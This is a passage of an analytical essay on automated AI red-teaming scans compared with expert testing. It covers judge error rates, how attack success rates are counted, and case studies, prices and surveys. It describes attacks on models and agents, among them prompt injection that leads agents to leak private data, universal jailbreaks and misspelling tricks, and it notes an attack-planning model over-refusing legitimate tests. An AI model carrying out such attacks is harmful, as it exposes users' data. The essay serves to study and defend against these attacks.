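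An automated judge can raise false alarms or miss successful attacks, but only the misses can produce a clean report. Timm and colleagues measured both errors by having members of their red team label 600 responses by hand. Their judge raised false alarms on 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, rising to a third in biology. It recorded a success only when three separate checks agreed, which probably explains why it missed so many. If the judge in the 40-goal scan missed successes at the same 23.6% rate, the upper bound on the true failure rate would rise from 7.2% to 9.4%.

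*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit by researchers in Munich and Montreal, covers many more responses but answers a narrower question. The researchers attacked four open-weight models, used one judge to pick out responses that looked harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. People rated 1,437 (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. The paper reverses these percentages, giving 78% as harmful. That can't be right, because it also reports fewer samples at each step up its five-point scale, on which the top three steps count as harmful.

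Nearly four in five of the first judge's alarms were therefore false, at least in this sample. That 78% is a share of the judge's alarms, whereas FPR is the share of all harmless responses that a judge flags. As the 5.75% example shows, even a modest FPR can make most alarms false when real successes are rare. The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of the same responses, and on average these judges did only slightly better than chance. The selection contained only hard cases that had already set off one judge, so the result doesn't show that judges are guessing when a model plainly refuses. Someone holding a clean report needs to know how many harmful responses the judge missed more than how many of its alarms were false. The audit can't show this, because nobody labelled the responses that the first judge had passed.

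Judge errors also distort comparisons, because the same judge can err more on one system's answers than on another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The reported success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems. They also cite a real case where changing the judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. A rule-based judge scored the same attack at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge using ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

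*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to allow for an imperfect judge when setting a pass mark. The tester estimates the judge's TPR and FPR from a small set of human-labelled responses, puts the highest acceptable failure rate into the formula in place of α, and then subtracts a margin for chance and for the uncertainty in those estimates.

For very low failure rates, this takes many human labels. With a limit of 1% and the judge from the earlier example, the formula gives a pass mark of 5.75%. If the tester has 10,000 judged responses and human labels on 100 harmful and 500 harmless ones, the margin lowers that to about 4.1%. A system that never failed would still show a failure rate of about 5% because of the judge's false alarms, so it would usually be rejected. Giving it a 50% chance of passing would take about 3,000 labelled harmless responses, or a judge with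 fewer false alarms. The method works better with looser limits, and Feng and colleagues illustrate it with a limit of 25%.

### One try or many

"Attack success rate" can refer to different quantities. A scan may send each attack once and count the successes, or try each goal many times and count the goal as achieved if any try works. The second method gives a higher number for the same system. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of working at least once in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. At 1% per try, 392 tries give a 98% chance.

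That example comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. A new jailbreak method had scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method's score was based on the best of 392 responses to each prompt, and the older one's on a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave Llama 2 7B each request 50 times without any jailbreak, at a setting that makes its answers highly variable, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

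Both ways of counting are valid. The success rate for one try applies to an attacker who gets a single chance, perhaps with one planted email, while the rate for many tries applies to a fraudster who can keep opening new chats. In CAISI's tests, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate over five hijacking tasks from 57% to 80%. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, so even a properly counted average combined trivial and serious failures.

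Repeated attempts at an attack aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5, now an old model, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would be 99%. Some attacks probably had almost no chance even when repeated, while others needed only a few attempts. Testers therefore can't reliably use a one-try scan to calculate the risk from a persistent attacker, and have to run the repeated attempts.

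More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. With a false positive rate of 5% and independent errors, 50 tries per goal would produce at least one false alarm on 92% of goals, even for a system that never failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a comparison in which Best-of-N, an attack that generates many responses and keeps the most harmful-looking one, had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

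A buyer who demands an attack success rate "below 5%" has to specify the attack goals, the number of tries and the judge, because otherwise a supplier can meet the threshold by changing any one of them.

### What a clean scan is good for

Some critics conclude from problems like these that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur accepts the criticisms but thinks this conclusion goes too far, and the arithmetic supports that view. An application that fails on 10% of attack goals has only a 1.5% chance of passing all 40 goals in a scan, if the goals are independent. Suppose last week's version failed six of the 40 (15%) and this week's fails none of the same 40 under the same judge. The developer then has good reason to think that something improved, because an application that still failed 15% of the time would pass all 40 only about once in 670 scans.

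A clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. For a test of 520 prompts meant to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate, Kaur calculates that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, because a system with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. With only 40 prompts, the single failure carries more. On whether a system can produce a certain harm at all, a failure is always stronger evidence, because one leaked customer record that a tester can reproduce proves that the application can leak records, while no number of clean scans proves that it can't.

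Readers need more than a percentage to judge how much weight a clean report deserves. Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each category of harm, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend also publishing the judge's error rates separately for each target and attack method. The table condenses these requirements and applies them to the 40-goal scan.

| What the report should state | The 40-goal scan |
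|---|---|
| Category of harm and type of attacker | Four categories of harmful content; a user who sends one plain request |
| What counts as one trial, with exact numbers of trials and failures | One goal, tried once; 40 trials, no failures |
| How many prompts or responses are related, and how closely | One prompt and one response per goal; correlation between goals unknown |
| 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 7.2% overall and 26% per category, if the goals are independent and the judge is perfect |
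| Judge's error rates on this target's answers | Missing |
| Success rates against a positive control and an acceptable system | Missing |
| Likelihood ratio, and the ratio required, fixed in advance | 0.82 for 1% against 0.5%; no requirement set |
| Resemblance to real use, and results with rewordings and new attacks | Not tested |
| The claim that the result supports | Failure on more than 7.2% of similar requests is unlikely, under the same assumptions |

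A careful customer could work out the number of trials and the upper bound from Microsoft's scorecard, but not the judge's error rates or the result of a control. The large AI developers have done little better. Kaur reviewed nine of their public disclosures and found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

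## What do scans find, and what do experts still find?

The best evidence for automation comes from Crucible, a free website run by the security company Dreadnode, where people practise attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of the site's challenges. In a typical challenge, the user wins by getting a language model to reveal a secret string of text, called the flag. Users can type messages into a chat window or write a program to send them.

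Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried with any automation and 47.6% of those they tried by hand. They solved 76.9% when they used automation alone and 63.1% when they combined it with manual work. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges.

Much of this advantage seems to come from persistence. Fewer than 2% of messages succeeded, and automated sessions averaged about 470 messages, compared with eight for manual ones. In one challenge, a chatbot could search a database but had to keep one table private. A program made 613 failed attempts to get the table's contents, more than most people would make by hand. Its next message misspelled the table's name, and the chatbot printed the contents while stating that it couldn't permit the request.

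### What the Crucible comparison leaves out

Users chose their own method, so the comparison is also between different kinds of people. Someone who writes a program to solve a puzzle is probably more skilled and more committed than someone who types a few messages and leaves. Crucible had many casual users. The median user sent 18 messages in total, and 41% never solved a challenge. Only 347 of roughly 6,600 user-challenge pairs involved any automation.

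The way the researchers sorted the sessions may have added to this difference. They inferred how users worked from the traffic rather than asking them. They initially labeled sessions of ten or fewer messages as manual and sessions of more than 1,000 as automated, and used a statistical classifier and two language models to help sort the less obvious cases. A visitor who lost interest after three messages would usually count as a manual failure, though quick successes would also count as manual. The mixed group's lower score doesn't show that human involvement hurts either, because some of these users may have turned to a program only after failing by hand.

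The choice of challenges doesn't explain the overall gap, although Mulla and colleagues warn that people are more likely to automate hard challenges because quick ones aren't worth writing a program for. If the manual users had faced the same mix of challenges as the users who automated, and had solved each at their usual rate, the paper's figures for each challenge imply that they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly what they did solve. Skill, persistence and the automation itself remain possible explanations, and the data can't separate them.

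The paper concludes that automation is better for systematic search and people are better at creative reasoning. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the overall advantage. On one challenge that the researchers class as systematic search, manual solvers took 3.9 minutes and automated ones took 25.8. The researchers also report that automation was twice as fast as manual work on the database challenge, but their table shows no manual solutions to it.

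Dreadnode sells automated red-teaming, so it has an interest in these results. A bigger problem for a buyer is that Crucible's users wrote or adapted programs for a particular target and could change any that failed. A customer who runs Microsoft's local scan on its default settings sends 40 stock requests and doesn't adapt them. The study is good evidence that a skilled attacker should automate, but it didn't test whether a default scan finds what a skilled attacker would.

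### An agent that plans the attacks

Dreadnode has since tried to automate some of the skill as well. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era: From Weeks to Hours* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes plain-language instructions about what to test. The agent chooses from more than 45 attack strategies and 450 ways of altering a prompt, runs the attacks and sorts the results by severity. Against Meta's Llama Scout, it ran 674 attacks on 68 goals in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

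A large time saving is believable, since connecting attack tools takes up much of a red-teamer's time. But nobody timed a human team on the same job. The three hours also covered only three attack strategies and five treatments of the prompt, one of which left it unchanged. Dheekonda and colleagues say a comprehensive assessment takes days.

Their headline success rate of 85% is hard to reconcile with their own results, which list 401 full jailbreaks (59.5% of the attacks), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. The 85% matches a count of 573 "findings", which is 152 more than the full and partial jailbreaks combined. The same table lists exactly 152 low-severity findings, so the headline figure seems to include 152 refusals.

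The severity ratings also need checking. One model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote the attacks and judged the answers. Among the findings it rated "high" was a software engineer job description written in gendered language, which could matter a great deal to a recruitment firm but very little to a company whose chatbot tracks parcels. Help Net Security also points out that Llama Scout is a mid-size open model from April 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

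Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the agent's choices with those of an expert. Dheekonda, who helped create PyRIT before joining Dreadnode, told Help Net Security that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, combining exploits in new ways, and testing kinds of systems that attackers have rarely tried. The agent's underlying model also sometimes misclassifies a legitimate test as a harmful request and refuses to plan it, most often on sensitive subjects such as self-harm, where a buyer would particularly want testing.

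### Flaws outside the model

Microsoft's own red team uses automation heavily and still considers people essential. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. Testing so many products entirely by hand had become impractical, and PyRIT let the team try more attacks and estimate how often a failure would recur. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn against using such tools to remove people from red teaming.

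One of their cases involved an application that used AI to process videos. It relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a specially made file to make the server send requests to internal resources that outsiders couldn't reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. An attack library of harmful requests would not have exposed the flaw, because it had nothing to do with the model's willingness to answer them.

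In another operation, the team combined several weaknesses. It used prompts in a less common language to identify the application's internal functions, planted instructions that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. The testers wrote the prompts by hand, and the second step depended on what they had learned in the first.

Some failures involve no attacker. Microsoft's testers checked for two that a library of hostile requests does not test for. They held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as people in distress, and worked with specialists in psychology and medicine to decide which answers were dangerous. They also asked an image generator for pictures of a secretary and a boss without specifying anyone's sex, and labelled 50 images per prompt themselves to check for stereotypes.

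Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI judges worked well on simple questions, such as whether a response contained hate speech, but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science. They also advise testers to consider what the target model can understand. A small model that can't read an encoded request is likely to pass that part of a scan for a reason unrelated to safety. This matters for Microsoft's scan because most of its attack strategies only change how the text is written.

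Mandiant's consultants found a similar mixture of AI and ordinary software flaws in their clients' systems during 2025. In one case from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), the testers changed a user ID to exploit a permissions flaw and save an instruction in someone else's profile. The AI agent then emailed that person's private data to the testers at every login. A test of the model alone would have missed the permissions flaw, while a conventional software test might have found it without showing how much damage the agent could do with it.

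Another client's chatbot handled malicious code safely when the code appeared in conversation. But when the testers asked it to summarise the application's log, it loaded the same code in a form that could run, and they gained access to other cloud resources. To find this flaw, they had to think of the log as another way into the system.

Experts can also stop a client from testing for the wrong thing. Leaders at one company wanted protection against theft of their model and poisoning of its training data, but their application used another company's model over the internet, so they had no model to steal or training data to poison. In another case, developers were storing chat histories in users' browsers, where an attacker could read or alter them. A customer choosing the risk categories for a scan can also test for the wrong thing.

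Both accounts come from people who do expert testing for a living, and they naturally feature memorable successes. Neither Microsoft nor Mandiant says how many of its findings a scan would also have caught, or what its experts missed. The cases show that a default AI scan cannot find some serious flaws, but not how common those flaws are.

Automated tools can sometimes find such flaws too. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* describes how an autonomous AI agent took over the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey in February 2026. It got in through a simple SQL injection in under two hours and exposed 46.5 million chat messages. Mandiant found the same type of flaw in several clients' AI applications, including a chatbot that looked up order numbers. A scan that sends harmful requests to a model would probably miss it, but automated penetration tests, such as those Amazon and Wiz sell,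 look for this kind of weakness. In such cases, the buyer may need a different automated tool, not a human expert.

### How much work a new attack takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the strength of a model's defences by how long experts need to break them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 describes tests in which its red-teamers attacked two leading systems released six months apart. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, in this case about misusing biology. They took ten minutes to find one for the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours for the later one, which required a new attack.

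The earlier system had a shallow flaw, meaning one that known, generic attacks expose, so an up-to-date scan could in principle have found it. The later system had a deep flaw, meaning one that takes a new idea or knowledge of the particular system to find. A scan using the attacks known at the time could have missed it.

By 2026, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. That year, it took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI responded by updating its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. Defences that looked strong on fixed sets of attacks have also failed against attackers who adapted to them.

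AISI found that some recent systems still gave way to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that companies often guarded against misuse in biology much better than in other subjects. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Scans are well suited to finding the weak systems. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results from the data company Scale AI on 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%. Running the same fixed prompts on those two again would find little more. The paper also recommends testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and having cybersecurity experts judge whether what it builds is dangerous.

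Experts automate their own work too. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It came out of expert research and is far from being a default setting. Expert-designed tests can also be cheap to run. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind Timm and colleagues' leaderboard, says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. Much of the disagreement over automation comes from treating "automated", "cheap" and "default" as the same thing. Evidence that automation can beat manual work doesn't show that a customer will get the same results from a seller's default settings.

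### Why AI companies still pay outsiders

AI companies still pay people to attack their models, even though they can automate such attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, opened a public contest called the Arena in September 2024. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that contestants in the first competition broke some open models within minutes. Better-defended models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but contestants usually broke them within about a day. The most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne.

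Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a competition to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded $300,000 in prizes. These attacks take more technical skill than arguing with a chatbot. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test frontier models. Contestants may use their own AI agents, but a person must direct them.

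Contests bring in far more people than a single expert team could. AISI reported in its review of 2025 that an agent red-teaming exercise it ran with Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. That number presumably counts successful attacks, many of which may exploit the same flaw. Contestants also test only what the organisers choose to include, so a bank can't assume that any of them has tested account rules like its own.

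In July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance, which supports 18 university labs on six continents and is recruiting specialists in particular languages, regions and types of attack. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says that no single internal team can fully supply this knowledge and that outside expertise is "in many cases" essential. This is a notable admission from a company that sells an automated scan. Microsoft's gifts to the labs may be modest, though. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000, and 18 gifts of that size would total $450,000. The gifts fund independent research and don't commit the labs to testing Microsoft's products.

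Contests and alliances show that well-informed companies expect people to find things their own tools miss, but not how much an ordinary customer would gain from hiring an expert after a scan.

### Which flaws go to whom

None of these studies ran a default scan and an expert team against the same application, so the division in the table is a judgement based on separate pieces of evidence. It distinguishes the default scan from automation that experts design or direct.

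| Kind of flaw | Default scan | Automation designed or directed by experts | Where people are still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks and disguises for stock harmful requests | Good, if the library is current | Good | Checking the judge's verdicts |
| Old weaknesses that return after an update | Good, if the attacks and judge stay the same | Good | Finding the cause |
| Failures that appear once in hundreds of tries | Poor at 40 goals | Very good | Deciding which goal deserves the effort |
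| Breaches of one company's own rules | Only if the customer supplies the rules and the judge can score them | Good once someone has stated the rules | Deciding what the rules are |
| Ordinary software flaws around the model | Usually outside its scope | Good, with a penetration-testing tool | Working out what the AI makes worse |
| Attacks that combine model, tools and software | Poor | Improving quickly | Unusual systems and new combinations |
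| New jailbreaks against strong defences | Poor | Sometimes successful | Inventing methods |
| Harm that depends on culture, emotion or specialist knowledge | Poor | Limited by the judge | Defining and recognising the harm |

Scans have an advantage in the top two rows because they apply the same attacks every time. This makes them better than a person at checking whether an update has undone an earlier fix. Paying an expert to spend a day retyping known jailbreaks wastes the client's money.

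Newer models are taking over more of the expert's work, especially in attacks with many steps. In December 2025, AISI reported that models could often complete the easiest of the first three stages in a simulated attack on a computer network but seldom the other two. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that a year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) says that frontier models can now discover unknown software flaws and chain complex exploits by themselves. Dheekonda listed new combinations of exploits among the things people do better, but that may soon change.

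Tests of AI agents increasingly involve two different tasks: breaking into a network and persuading a chatbot to do something like give a refund. The law firm ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) likens such a test to a security assessment of the whole system, with the complication that the agent under test may help plan the attack on the systems around it. A capable agent can therefore make the tester's job easier.

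Better models will probably do less to replace the people who decide what counts as harm. An agent can't determine from hacking skill alone whether a bank would rather refuse a legitimate customer or risk paying a fraudster. Someone at the bank would still have to answer that question, even if an agent asked it.

Customers also won't automatically get the new abilities when they run a scan. A frontier model that studies one application for hours uses far more computing power than 40 stock requests. Amazon already charges by the hour for its automated penetration test, so a seller that wants to keep its default scan cheap has a reason to offer the deeper search as an optional extra.

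## Who can now test that could not before?

Microsoft's scan costs very little to run on its standard settings. Microsoft charges for the judge by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than a word. Microsoft's *Achieve End-to-End Observability in Azure AI Foundry* (2025) lists the May 2025 price as $20 per million tokens read and $60 per million written, and its *Observability in Foundry Control Plane pricing overview* confirms that red-teaming is billed as AI evaluation. If the judge reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100 for each answer, a 240-attack scan costs about $6, plus the separate charge for running the target.

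### The price of a scan and the price of an expert

Running an agent as the target can cost far more than judging its responses, because one message may set off several model calls. In *AI Security Testing Costs Overview*, the software consultancy Netguru describes using Promptfoo to attack its own sales agent. It allowed 5,000 tokens per request at $10 per million tokens, or 5 cents a request. It priced nine full test sets, each based on a published risk list, standard or law, at between $273 and $1,239 a run. Using fewer attack strategies and only five test cases per type of flaw cut the cost of the sets it retried to between $61 and $127. But five clean results rule out only failure rates above 45%, so the cheaper runs provide much weaker evidence.

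Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* lists a free tier with 10,000 probes a month, each being one request to the target. Four of Netguru's nine full runs would exceed that allowance. Users still pay for the target, which would cost $500 for 10,000 probes at Netguru's rate.

Few commercial sellers publish prices. Of the six platforms that Agent Security Index compared in November 2026, only Enkrypt AI did, with a free plan and others at $149 and $1,499 a month. According to Enkrypt AI's *Secure your Agents in Production*, a comprehensive assessment takes 5,000 credits. The $149 plan starts with 5,000 credits and adds 250 a month, and customers can carry over no more than twice their monthly allowance. A customer on that plan who wants a second full assessment therefore has to buy more credits. The $1,499 plan starts with enough credits for two assessments and adds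 1,000 a month, a fifth of what another assessment takes.

HiltLock sells an automated run against one production system for $500 on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for cloud software. The listing is unusually clear that the run happens "with no human in the loop". Human verification costs extra.

Prices for expert testing vary more. The security firm Blaze directs customers whose web applications have AI features to its $8,999 manual testing package, which includes one retest of the fixes and costs as much as 18 HiltLock runs. In Britain, Razorthorn offers public bodies AI red-teaming at £950 to £1,250 a day. Another supplier's rate card on the government's cloud marketplace, *G Cloud 14* (2026), lists AI penetration testing at £1,600 a day, a third more than an ordinary test. Faculty, an AI company, quotes £700 to £3,000 for a broader safety service that includes red-teaming.

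Blaze's *Penetration testing for startups* puts a typical assessment at 5 to 20 person-days. At the rates from Razorthorn and the rate card, testing one application would cost about £4,750 to £32,000. Larger exercises cost more. TrustedSec puts a conventional red-team assessment, not focused on AI, at $40,000 to $80,000 for a mid-size company. The UK's science department (DSIT) paid £160,750 for one contract, according to its *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024).

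### How many organizations test

When OpenAI announced the Promptfoo deal in March 2026, it said more than 25% of Fortune 500 companies (at least 125) trusted the tools. Eight months earlier, Promptfoo counted more than 125,000 developers using its open-source software but only a little over 30 Fortune 500 companies using its paid platform, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Sales may have grown quickly, or OpenAI's figure may include companies where a few developers use the free version.

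The number of developers is also a poor measure of red-teaming. Promptfoo's software also checks the quality of ordinary answers, so a developer could use it every day without running an adversarial test. Its 27,000 or so stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, are more like bookmarks than a record of use. None of these numbers measures how many scans anyone has run.

Surveys cover testing more directly, but companies that sell testing or security products commissioned all four in the table. The figures come from Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), Stephens's *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't*, Datacentre Solutions' *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications* and THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026).

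| Sponsor and its business | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pentera, automated security testing | 300 senior executives at US firms with at least 3,000 employees, December 2025 | 52% include AI systems in their penetration tests |
| HackerOne, bug bounties and security testing | 303 security leaders, January–February 2026 | 66% formally test most of their AI systems |
| Applause, software testing | More than 4,400 people, including developers and software testers, 2025 | About a third of organizations use rigorous methods such as red-teaming |
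| Kiteworks, data security | 225 security, IT and risk leaders in ten industries | 6% of education organizations have red-teamed their AI |

The results differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. HackerOne asked about formal security testing, and the methods Stephens lists include scanning a model's software for known weaknesses, which isn't red-teaming. Even within Pentera's survey, 68% of respondents said their offensive security programmes tested for prompt injection, more than the 52% who used penetration testers on AI systems.

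HackerOne also advertises a 28-point "AI Security Gap". According to IT Brief New Zealand's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026), the company subtracts the 66% of firms that test most of their AI systems from the 94% that run more such systems than a year ago. These percentages measure different things, and a firm that added one chatbot and tested it thoroughly would count towards both.

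The 6% figure for education is the most alarming and the least reliable. If the 225 respondents were split roughly evenly across Kiteworks' ten industries, about 22 came from education, and 6% of them would be one or two people.

As a rough guess from these surveys, between a third and a half of larger organizations probably attack their own AI systems on purpose. We don't know how many of them use automated scans to do it. Neither the Pentera nor the HackerOne survey covers small firms, for which a low price should matter most. HackerOne's respondents all worked at organizations with more than $250 million in revenue.

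### Who gains

Lack of expertise seems to hold large companies back more than price does. When Pentera asked respondents for their two biggest obstacles to securing AI, 50% named a lack of expertise, 30% named unclear testing methods and 17% named budget. These companies spend an average of $2.48 million a year on cybersecurity, so a start-up that can't afford $8,999 would probably answer differently. A free tool lets that start-up's developers test what they would otherwise launch untested.

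Developers who build on open-weight models may gain the most. They often run a model without a cloud provider's filter, and Scale AI's results suggest that even a fixed set of prompts can expose many flaws. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) shows beginners how to scan such a model with garak, a free tool from NVIDIA, on hardware they already own.

Testing is harder for public bodies that buy finished AI products. HiltLock attacks only systems that customers have verified they control. This is a sensible precaution, but a school that rents an AI tutor presumably couldn't scan it without the supplier's cooperation. The school would have to rely on whatever report the supplier chose to share. In the Kiteworks survey, only 36% of organizations across all industries could see how their suppliers handled data in AI systems.

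Users of less common languages get uneven coverage. Microsoft's scan has a setting for attacks in several languages, which the workshop *M12 · Red Teaming* teaches developers to use. However, Microsoft's tests for data leaks and prohibited actions by agents work only in English. For any other language, a developer needs to know whether the attacks read like something a local user would write and whether the judge understands the answers. Microsoft has recruited outside language specialists, which suggests that choosing a language in the settings isn't enough to ensure either.

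Location can be a barrier too. In mid-2025, Microsoft offered the scan in four cloud regions, one in the United States and three in Europe. That could have ruled it out for a company elsewhere that had to keep its data in its own country.

The harms a scan covers depend on the product and often on the plan, so a company that says it has scanned its chatbot could have tested for few harms or many. Enkrypt AI's free plan includes only basic red-teaming, and customers need the $1,499 plan for "multi-modal" tests, which go beyond text. HiltLock lists 27 families of attack and can test a voice agent by phoning it. Promptfoo's plugins are each aimed at one type of flaw, and Netguru's runs used between 13 and 59 of them, depending on the list it chose.

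### What the buyer still has to supply

Microsoft advertised its scan in May 2025 with the words "No specialized expertise required." In the 2025 talk that AI Engineer summarised, a Microsoft speaker said that engineers need security and AI-risk specialists working alongside them. The two statements are compatible if the first is only about starting the scan.

Someone first has to decide what to test. As Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* points out, a chatbot, a drug-discovery system and a help-desk tool may all use generative AI but have different risks. A hospital that accepts a red-teaming tool's default categories may spend its money testing for hate speech and never find out whether its AI system gives one patient's results to another.

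Setting up an open-source tool also takes some care. Netguru's engineers had to write an adapter to connect Promptfoo to their agent. Agent Security Index warns that the web platform of Tencent's scanner, A.I.G, has no authentication and should not be put on the public internet. A novice who ignored this warning could leave the scanner open to strangers.

Reading the results can cost more than producing them. Suppose a scan yields 5,000 answers, nearly all harmless, and the judge raises false alarms at the 2.3% rate that Timm and colleagues measured for theirs. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need nearly ten hours to dismiss the 115 or so false alarms, which is more than £1,100 of expert time at Razorthorn's lowest rate. The 5,000 requests would have cost $250 at Netguru's rate. The reviewer would still have to assess the real failures, and Netguru found it hard to tell how closely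 automated findings matched what an attacker could exploit.

The person who runs a scan may not have the authority to fix the problems it finds. A fix may mean rewriting the model's instructions, removing a tool from an agent or changing the software around it. In Pentera's survey, 56% of companies split responsibility for AI security among several teams, and only 20% gave it to the security team alone. A scan can give these teams the same reproducible failure to look at, but someone still has to decide which team should act.

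### Attackers can use the tools too

Agent Security Index lists ten open-source tools for testing AI, and anyone can download them. A hosted service such as HiltLock can check that a customer controls the target, but the makers of a downloadable program can't stop someone from running it against a stranger's chatbot.

The reason to worry about this is that automation makes persistence more effective, as the Crucible study found, and an attacker may need only one success. The attacker also avoids much of the cost, because the company that runs the targeted chatbot pays for its answers, as Netguru did when it tested its own agent.

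Supporters of open tools can reply that many of the techniques are already public and that a capable attacker can write a script, perhaps with an AI model's help, so restricting the tools would hinder small defenders more than determined attackers. Defenders can also test before launch, with full knowledge of the system and no limit on the number of messages, while an attacker usually starts with less information and risks being blocked. If the defender has already run the same tool and fixed the problems it found, an attacker using it should find fewer.

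There is plenty of evidence that attackers use AI, but much less that they use these red-teaming tools. In a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organization, 95% of respondents believed that attackers were using AI, and 78% of organizations had seen confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks. These figures don't separate red-teaming tools from other uses of AI, such as writing phishing emails. Stephens reports HackerOne's finding that 84% of organizations had experienced AI-related attacks or vulnerabilities in the past year. That figure is even less useful here because it includes hallucinations, which can occur without an attacker.

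The argument for keeping the tools open looks stronger, because attackers have substitutes that a small firm without security staff may lack. But defenders benefit only if they act on the results. A company that never scans its chatbot, or doesn't fix the flaws it finds, is worse off if the tools make the chatbot's flaws easier for strangers to find.

Access to a scan therefore doesn't guarantee security, and its price is a poor guide to who will become safer. A two-person start-up that controls its own code can run garak for free, find that a known jailbreak works, and change the application the same afternoon. A school district with a much larger budget may be unable to scan its supplier's AI tutor, let alone fix it.

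## What did automated scanning do for software security?

Companies have sold automated security tests for ordinary software for more than 20 years, so their effects are easier to study than those of AI scans. Most of these tests fall into four types. Static analysis looks for dangerous patterns in a program's source code without running the program. A black-box web scanner attacks a running website without seeing its code. Fuzzing feeds a program millions of random or altered inputs and watches for crashes. Dependency alerts warn developers when an outside component, such as the outdated FFmpeg in Microsoft's video application, has a known flaw.

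The web scanner is the security tool most similar to the AI scan. A web scanner follows links to find every place where a visitor can enter data, submits hostile text there, and checks the resulting pages for signs that the attack worked, such as a database error. Sellers called this "point-and-click" penetration testing and made much the same promise as Microsoft.

### What scanners find

Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010), in *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, ran eleven web scanners against WackoPicko, a photo-sharing site they had built with 16 flaws. They ran three rounds of tests, and in the last they logged in and visited each vulnerable page themselves to show the scanner where to look. No scanner found more than six flaws in any round, and every scanner missed the same eight. A group of students with average security skills found 15 of the 16.

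The scanners did well on flaws that leave a recognisable trace. All eleven found a search box that would run an attacker's code in a visitor's browser, though one found it only in the last round. None detected that a customer could apply the same discount coupon repeatedly until an order cost nothing. The site returns a normal page each time, so a tester has to know how coupons are supposed to work to spot the problem. The scanners missed other flaws because they couldn't create an account or upload a picture. One scanner got into the administrators' area by guessing "admin" as both username and password, but didn't report it.

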